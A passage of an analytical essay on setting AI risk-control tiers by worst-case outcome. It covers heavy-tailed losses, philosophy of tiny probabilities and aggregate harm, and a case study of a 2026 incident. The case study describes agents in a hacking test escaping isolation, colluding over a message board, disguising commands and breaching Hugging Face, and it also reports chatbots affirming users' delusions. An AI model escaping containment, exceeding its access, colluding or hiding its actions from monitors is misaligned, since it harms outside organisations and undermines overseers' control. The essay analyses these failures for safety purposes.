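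Trout and colleagues conclude that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers do little to control extreme cases. They don't estimate a tail index, and they describe the incident data as too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. Several of them also work for insurers or for a company set up to underwrite AI risk. But if failures are becoming rarer and larger, a company's own recent record will be an increasingly poor guide to future losses.

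There is even less data on AI catastrophes. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there have been too few to estimate how strongly extreme losses move together, and that the only option is to borrow figures from events such as cloud outages. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which models disasters caused by frontier AI, gives the exponential distribution as one of the simplest assumptions about the size of each loss. A modeller who adopts it for convenience is also assuming that little harm lies beyond the cut-off.

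The cyber evidence makes heavy-tailed losses the more reasonable working assumption for agents with wide access to software. The evidence supports that assumption less strongly for a system like the staff-handbook chatbot, which has few ways to cause a large loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when losses have no known limit and an assessor doesn't know the shape of the tail, no amount of data alone can show where it is safe to cut the tail off.

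Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. The poorer people are then, the more that unit is worth to them. If *Y* is the logarithmic growth in consumption, the unit's value is proportional to e^(−η*Y*), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, halving future consumption makes the unit four times as valuable.

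Economists must estimate the spread of *Y* from a finite number of observations. Even if *Y* follows a thin-tailed bell curve, uncertainty about its spread gives their forecast of *Y* a heavier tail, which falls off like that of a Pareto distribution. More observations make this tail lighter, but no finite number makes it thin. As collapses get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of the extra unit rises, so the expected value of that unit is infinite.

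To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. His theorem is that, for any fixed amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as that payment rises. An analyst can cut off a thin tail at some point and know that nothing important is missing, but Weitzman finds no such general assurance for heavy tails.

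Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that rare events can matter enormously but thinks the theorem's conditions are seldom met. An infinite result requires both heavy tails and that the value people place on an extra unit of consumption grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that the kind of utility function Weitzman uses implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision.

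Nordhaus also tests the theorem against data. Weitzman's main uncertain quantity is the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, and ice cores suggest an upper limit of about 12°C, which would cut off its tail. Falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 had a tail index of about 4.2, or 2.4 for collapses of more than 70%. Neither index is low enough to give an infinite result at ordinary levels of risk aversion. But the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and these records contain no global collapse, so, like a company's clean record, they are weak evidence about whether one could happen.

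Weitzman had anticipated the argument from limits. Putting a bound on losses removes the infinity, but the answer may then depend heavily on where the bound is, which often nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

Nordhaus's most useful contribution for tiering is a simple test. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat the analysis for 1,000 years, then 10,000, and see whether the building rules change. We can do the same for the three agents, using the earlier tier boundaries of $100,000 and $10 million. All three are in Tier 2 at cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, the realistic worst outcomes for the Pareto agents are $22 million and $66 million, which move them to Tier 3. The exponential agent's is $2 million, and it would stay in Tier 2 until the cut-off reached about 1 in 10^20.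 An assessor who is unsure of the distribution can run this test with several plausible ones.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

If assessors must count rare disasters, the least likely ones could end up determining every decision. Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some larger benefit would be worth more even at that probability. Applied to losses, it implies that for any finite sum, some harm is so vast that a company should pay that sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

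Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one unattractive feature. Their argument is about gains, but a similar one works for losses. A 99.9% chance of a vastly larger loss seems worse than a certain loss of $1 million. Reducing the probability by another 0.1% of its current value and making the loss vastly larger again seems worse still. After about 28,000 such steps, the probability is below one in a trillion.

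Someone who accepts every step must prefer the certain loss to the tiny chance, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who rejects a step is timid, because they let a minute fall in probability outweigh any increase in harm. The only other option is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

A probability cut-off is timid in this sense. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a company would ignore a trillion-dollar loss with a probability just below that limit, even though a billion-dollar loss just above it would set the tier. Using expected harm is reckless if losses have no upper limit. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) examines the case for and against both positions at book length, so a company cannot expect philosophers to settle the question before it sets its tiers.

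With α = 1.5, about 90% of the expected harm that a 1% cut-off misses comes from losses with exceedance probabilities between 1% and 1 in 100,000. A company can count those losses without paying anything to prevent a one-in-a-trillion event. The objection to counting very unlikely losses gets stronger as α approaches 1. At α = 1.1, about 15% of the expected loss comes from losses with exceedance probabilities below one in a billion, where no evidence could confirm the estimate.

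Nordhaus also limits the objection by arguing that if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much they add to expected harm. A company can likewise ask how much of the tail each control would remove. For example, requiring human approval for database changes would not prevent a disaster that the agent could cause without changing the database.

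### What a limit on losses changes

No AI system can cause an infinite loss, just as no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the available data better, even for losses that must have a limit. Once we include the limit, expected harm is finite and the share of it beyond the cut-off has a definite value, even when α is below 1.

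Even with a distant cap on losses, most of the expected loss can lie beyond the 1% cut-off. If losses for the agent with α = 1.1 are capped at $1 billion, a thousand times its realistic worst outcome, the share beyond the cut-off falls from 66% to 51%. With the same cap and α = 0.7, which is close to several of the cyber estimates, the share is 92%. Raising the second agent's cap to $10 billion doubles its expected loss, although its losses would exceed $1 billion only about once in 12,600 years. This is a small-scale version of Weitzman's problem, because the expected loss depends on a cap that few assessors could determine.

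A limit on losses can substantially reduce the share of harm beyond the cut-off if the limit is close to it. Suppose the agent with α = 1.1 can lose only the money in an account that holds $2 million. The share beyond the cut-off falls to 23%, and no loss can be more than twice the realistic worst outcome. Weitzman makes the same exception for risks that can affect only a small part of what a person or society owns. A company can sometimes create such a limit for an AI agent by restricting its permissions, without estimating the tail. But the limit has to cover every kind of loss the agent could cause; a cap on payments, for example, wouldn't stop the agent from leaking customer records.

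## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion as a test of realistic ceilings

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been monitoring other work more closely because it considered that work riskier. The case therefore shows what can happen when a company sets its ceiling (the worst outcome it treats as realistic) too low.

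### What happened

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

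The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customers.

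The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts.

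The immediate consequences were limited, although *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, and that experts estimate computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. Under the tier boundaries used earlier for the database agent, that cost alone would rule out Tier 1.

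The damage might have been greater if the agents had kept running. METR found that many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators thought OpenAI had probably shut down the evaluations without realising what the agents were doing. Hugging Face says it caught and contained the attack itself, but it may also have been lucky that the runs ended when they did.

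Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, the day after an internal alert. It disclosed their involvement publicly on 21 July.

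### Which controls were missing

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the standard instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without the automated reviewer that checks risky actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its standard customer set-up could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. A test of hacking ability has to let the model hack, but it is less clear that the test has to omit the instructions to stay within bounds.

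Another missing control was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs. It considered these "the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. By that standard, a test in an isolated environment looked safer.

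This reasoning is close to tiering by realistic worst outcome, although OpenAI does not use the term. It also assumes that the isolation will work, just as American reactor designers assumed that the containment would hold. An assessor who scores a system as though one of its controls cannot fail learns little about what happens when that control fails.

OpenAI's formal rules had a similar gap. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for models rated "High", but during development only for models rated "Critical". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", so the framework did not require safeguards during the model's development.

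OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*).

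A *New York Times* report, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), suggests another cause. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, and the employees say OpenAI added no security measures. If this is right, incentives were part of the problem, because the people who decided how much monitoring the tests needed also wanted to meet a release date.

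### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI was monitoring with its ordinary security tools, which raised alarms before the intrusion.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents probing the internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
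| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the research environment | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved those monitors with hindsight. Staff had let the run continue after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, so an extra day's warning would have helped only if someone had been ready to stop the test.

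### The case for a tail event

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents that drew them away from their own tasks. The agents also needed several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI calls the incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

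Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She was surprised that hundreds of agents cooperated and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. An assessor who had put this scenario in a risk register in June would probably have struggled to get anyone to take it seriously.

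But the combination was less of a coincidence than it sounds. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and getting stuck gave agents a reason to look for help. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An assessor who multiplied the probabilities of these factors as if they were independent, as the reactor vendors did with their backup systems, would get a figure much too low.

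The number of runs also matters, because a tail event for a single agent can be close to certain across the whole test. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If only one run in 10,000 would lead an agent to start a message board, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one board among 30,000 runs. Other agents could then find the board and join in.

Other incidents show that agents overstepping their limits was a recognised type of failure, which makes it harder to call this one a freak event. Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent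 root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents across major developers, including agents faking results as well as escaping. These counts don't include the number of runs that went well, so they cannot give a rate.

### The case that it was foreseeable

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover new flaws in widely used real software. Several other benchmarks gave similar evidence.

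Epoch AI, a research group, concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict. Its argument is also about what the models could do, not what they would do. A model might be able to break into a company but almost never try. The ability alone makes a break-in causally describable, but applying a probability cut-off also requires some idea of how often a model will attempt one.

OpenAI also had evidence about that, because by 7 July agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service. Even an assessor who counted only outcomes with a precedent would have had to include another escape. Breaching an outside company was a further step, but not a large one for models that were good at hacking and had already got out once. The evidence doesn't justify treating the probability as tiny, even though it can't be estimated precisely.

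The argument that the outcome was foreseeable is therefore stronger, provided that "the outcome" means a class of events. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that 700 agents would cooperate against Hugging Face, but it could have predicted that agents might escape from a hacking test and attack something outside it. If the probability cut-off had applied to the whole class, as recommended earlier, OpenAI could not have excluded the event on the grounds that its details were unusual.

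### Kapoor and Narayanan's reading

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) emphasize the controls more than the forecast. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the intrusion. But they don't consider the problem solved, because controlling more capable agents will require better methods.

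If they are right, stronger isolation and a firm rule for stopping suspicious runs could have prevented the intrusion whatever the agents were trying to do, even if OpenAI had not imagined the full scenario. This supports having some basic controls in every tier, so that safety depends less on guessing the worst outcome correctly. The claim can't be tested, but the decision to continue after the 27 June alert makes it plausible.

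Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Tiering schemes that attach most of their controls to deployment also pay too little attention to the risks of development and testing.

They are more optimistic about future warnings because they think these incidents came to light while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. If small failures reliably come before large ones, a company can correct a tier that is too low before the mistake leads to serious harm. Cotra is less confident. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators, and she thinks future groups of agents could hide much better. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in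 about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Small failures also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had several before July.

### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning. The requirement covers all tool use by Astra, a newer model whose hacking abilities might be Critical. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

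The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of only the computing it covers, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work made up 30% of the computing OpenAI uses to run its models, monitoring would add about 6% to the total cost of that computing.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said that both the intrusion and Astra's abilities had prompted the changes. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late September it paused training of its latest models again. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says OpenAI had just reported another case of agents reaching the internet without permission, the first since it took preventive measures. The company had also moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources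 out of training.

These changes shift the threshold for monitoring but keep the tiers. Models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol don't need the new monitoring, and Astra needs more of it than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The basis for the tiers has changed more fundamentally. OpenAI now monitors capable models even inside isolated tests, and it is designing its new environments on the assumption that any single part may fail. It therefore no longer assumes that isolation will hold, as it did when it judged the July tests safe.

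The new line still depends on knowing how capable a model is. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that this is getting harder to know, and that OpenAI can rely less on chain-of-thought monitoring as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning. A model could therefore be placed below the line by mistake, and monitoring might miss some of what models above it do.

In the longer term, OpenAI wants to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, which would make monitoring a basic control instead of one reserved for the top tiers. Unlike a fixed tier, the system is designed to save effort by having lightweight detectors check everything the model produces and using more resource-intensive ones only when something looks suspicious. This partly answers the engineer Daniel Alabi's criticism, reported in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), that OpenAI had relied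 on an assessment made at the start of the test, even though a long task can create new risks as it proceeds.

### The Medicare breach and the limits of two cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government says OpenAI notified it 84 days after the breach, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for part of that time.

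If the breach did little direct damage, an assessor who looked only at damage would put it in a low tier. But it was much more useful as a warning, because it showed, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that an OpenAI agent could get into a government system. If OpenAI had noticed and understood the breach in June, it would have had another reason not to resume the tests on 7 July. Rules for reporting incidents therefore need to cover what a failure reveals as well as how much damage it did.

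The two breaches are not independent evidence. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June that involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures the company has since dropped. The breaches also attracted attention because they went wrong. Nobody has published the number of similar tests that ran with equally light controls and did no harm, so we cannot use the incidents to estimate how often such controls fail or to judge whether the savings were worth the risk. Two breaches also don't show how bad the worst ones could be.

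The events show that it is unsafe to choose a system's controls by assuming its isolation will hold. They also count against Premise 1, since METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. But they don't prove that tiering by realistic worst outcome must fail, because an assessor who allowed for a failure of isolation could have used the same principle to put the ExploitGym tests in a higher tier. The harder problem for the principle is that OpenAI treated the tests as lower-risk despite having benchmark results, security alerts and, reportedly, written warnings from its own staff.

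## When many small harms add up

The intrusion at Hugging Face was a single event that people could notice and investigate. An AI system can also do serious harm through many errors that are each too small for anyone to investigate. Such accumulated harm tests Premise 3, that the worst remaining outcome summarises the risk well enough, and Premise 1, that assessors can score each item separately.

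### The refund agent and the payments agent

If an agent takes *N* actions in a period, and each has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *h*, then:

total expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

Doubling the number of actions doubles the expected harm but leaves the tier unchanged, because the tier depends on the realistic worst outcome of a single action.

Suppose a refund agent handles 2,000,000 cases a month, makes a mistake in 0.5% of them and loses $40 on each mistake. Suppose also that a payments agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of losing $250,000 at once. The tier boundaries are still $100,000 and $10 million.

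| | Refund agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 2,000,000 cases | 1 month of operation |
| *p* | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| *h* | $40 | $250,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $400,000 | $250 |
| Tier by realistic worst outcome | 1 | 2 |

The payments agent gets the stricter controls, although the refund agent's expected harm is 1,600 times as large. The refund loss is also close to certain. If the errors are independent, there will usually be between 9,800 and 10,200 a month, for a loss of $392,000 to $408,000. A loss that happens every month is realistic by any definition, and the principle misses it only because no single case costs more than $40.

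Premise 1 holds in this example. An assessor can record *p* and *h* for a single case and multiply them by *N* later. The expected total will be right even if the errors share a cause, although a shared cause would make the worst months much worse. Premise 3 fails because the largest *h* does not reflect how often the agent acts.

One fix is to score a month of operation instead of a single case. The refund agent's realistic worst outcome is then about $400,000, which puts it in Tier 2 with the payments agent. But the tier now depends on the period the assessor chooses. The refund agent loses about $13,000 in a day, which would put it in Tier 1, and its losses reach the $10 million boundary of Tier 3 after 25 months. The payments agent is in Tier 2 for any of these periods.

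The two agents also need different controls. A person should probably approve the payments agent's largest transfers. For the refund agent, a weekly check of a random sample of cases would be more useful, perhaps along with a cap on total refunds. Moving the refund agent up a tier would not help much if the higher tier only adds approvals.

### What the chatbot figures measure

Conversational AI has a very large *N* because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. The Pulitzer Center puts the first group at 560,000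 people out of 800 million weekly users. Each of the other two groups would be about 1.2 million people.

These figures measure prevalence, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been unwell without it, and some may have got useful help. The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors because the conditions are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would produce the whole 0.07% without finding one real case. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even experts differ over what counts as a bad answer.

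OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that weekly users had grown to more than 900 million but gave no new rates. By September 2026 the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rate still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure estimates how many people a bad answer could hurt. Calculating expected harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT leaves such a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and by how much.

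These emergencies are also a poor example for critics of the principle to use, because a user's death is a realistic worst outcome for a general-purpose chatbot. An assessor who applied the principle properly would already put the chatbot in a high tier. The principle would miss the milder harms. OpenAI says that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in understanding the full range of conversations. We would expect such a gap if evaluators chose what to test by its worst outcome.

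### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring milder harms. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

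About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like these.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted or coached, and then regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily.

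The size of the risk depends heavily on whether it is assessed per conversation or per person. If everyone faced the same 0.048% risk per conversation, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a 16% chance of at least one such episode in a year. But the risk is uneven. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The same vulnerable people may therefore account for many of the cases, in which case fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often.

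Sharma and colleagues say their rates are probably a lower bound, since a user who regrets something may never return to say so. But the graders made mistakes, and the rates may not apply to other chatbots. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack but also an interest in the result. The largest gap is *h*, because a user who believes a conspiracy theory for an afternoon and one who leaves a marriage over it could each count as one case.

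### Harm that builds up in one person

Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, so they could not see whether harm built up in the same user over months. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety assessments routinely miss this kind of buildup. They give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but after many sessions the user may find it much harder to consider any other explanation.

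This case is a bigger problem for Premise 1 than the refund agent was. Each of the refund agent's errors costs $40, no matter when it happens. But if the hundredth reassurance does more damage than the first, an assessor cannot work out *h* from a single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) likewise proposes judging the mental-health safety of chatbots by trajectories instead of end points.

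Li and colleagues base their case on social media research, which they say does not prove that chatbots have the same effects. One study they cite found that social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others and little change in the rest. An average across all users could hide a group that was getting steadily worse. They also cite a four-week trial that found no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

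The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. At the end, users of the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the user of the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

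That effect is small, the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, and people did not spend less time with others. But no reviewer could find the effect by reading a conversation, and it would matter if it persisted across hundreds of millions of users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to use the app, so the study is much weaker evidence of cause. But it ran long enough that delayed harm might appear.

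### Parfit and Kagan on imperceptible harm

Philosophers have asked whether an act can be wrong if nobody could notice the difference it makes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines 1,000 torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In a second version, the "harmless torturers" each press a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

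As the example shows, if an assessor mistakenly rounds an imperceptible harm down to zero, *N* × *p* × *h* is zero however large *N* is. Many severity scales encourage this mistake by starting at "negligible". Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

The main objection is that this doesn't explain why any one torturer should stop. The victims would feel no better if one did, and if two pains feel exactly the same, it is unclear how one can be worse. The objection has little force when one company runs all the copies of a chatbot, because that company is like the torturer in the first version, who turns the same switch 1,000 times and clearly causes the result. The objection has more force when a person uses products from a dozen companies, each of which could truthfully say that its contribution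 made no noticeable difference.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan answers the objection with probabilities. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered. Kagan thinks supposedly imperceptible harms work the same way. If we asked a victim after every turn of the switch how much it hurt, the answer would have to change at some point, and that turn would have made a difference.

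An assessor who is tiering AI controls can often give a tiny harm a definite value. If 10,000 flattering replies cause a user to lose one friendship on average, the expected harm of each reply is a ten-thousandth of a friendship, even though most of the replies do no harm.

Julia Nefsky objects, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), that a victim's report could change at a given turn even if that turn didn't change how the pain felt. The border between "mild" and "severe" is vague, so there may be no single turn that crosses it. Critics also point out that real supply chains have slack, so the chance that one purchase triggers an order may be much lower than one in 25. A company with millions of conversations can avoid most of this problem by measuring the total harm directly, comparing large groups of users as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

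### Whether small harms to different people can outweigh a large one

Multiplying by *N* also implies that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many millions of viewers the interruption would annoy.

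This is a good philosophical argument for ranking by the worst outcome. If a hospital's AI system could kill a patient, the hospital should not give it weaker controls than an appointment system just because the appointment system wastes a minute of everyone's time. But the argument depends on each person losing almost nothing. In Parfit's example, each victim receives 1,000 tiny increases in pain and ends up in severe pain. An assessor needs to know how much harm reaches each person as well as the total. If the refund agent underpaid 10,000 customers by $40 each, few would suffer much, but if it underpaid 100 customers by $40 on 100 occasions, each would lose $4,000.

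### Kahn and the tyranny of small decisions

Unlike the torturers' victims, most chatbot users choose what happens to them. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn explains how a series of free choices can still lead to a result that the people who made them would reject. Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway because travellers usually preferred to drive or fly. The railway was the only service that ran reliably in bad weather. Residents might have paid to keep it if anyone had asked them, but they only ever decided how to make their next trip.

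Kahn's argument is another reason not to treat a user's satisfaction with each conversation as proof that the conversations are acceptable in total. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average.

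The main objection is that the railway may have closed because people did not value it enough to cover its costs. The claim that the public would have voted to keep it is hard to prove. Similarly, chatbot users might accept slightly less satisfying friendships in return for an adviser who is always available. A fair test would be to tell people about the three-week results and then ask which kind of AI they wanted as the default. If most still chose the agreeable one, Kahn's argument would not apply to them.

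### Benefits add up too

Anyone who multiplies small harms by a large *N* has to do the same for small benefits. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who says that Americans living at least half an hour's drive from a hospital send about 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and that seven in ten messages arrive outside clinic hours. These numbers measure use rather than benefit, but the total benefit could be large if even a small share of the answers helped. Li and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after use.

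This reply is right about whether to run a system at all. Suppose the refund agent saves $3 of staff time on each case. Its errors cost an average of 20 cents a case, so the agent leaves the company $5.6 million a month better off.

However, tiers determine which controls a system gets, and a large net benefit doesn't settle that. An automatic check that costs 5 cents a case and catches half the errors would cost $100,000 a month and save $200,000, so the company should buy it however profitable the agent already is. Having a person review every case for $2 would cost $4 million a month and save at most $400,000, so the company should not do that. By the same reasoning, no control on the payments agent is worth more than $250 a month, unless a sudden loss of $250,000 would do the company more than $250,000 worth of damage.

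The reply fails when the benefits go to one group and the harms to another. If the refund agent's errors are underpayments, the company keeps both the $3 and the $40. The reply can also fail for one person if the benefit is immediate and the harm is delayed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support had an advantage only when people had chosen it, but that it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. Counting benefits and harms right after a conversation could therefore make the balance look better than it will be a year later.

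### Small harms can be noticed and corrected

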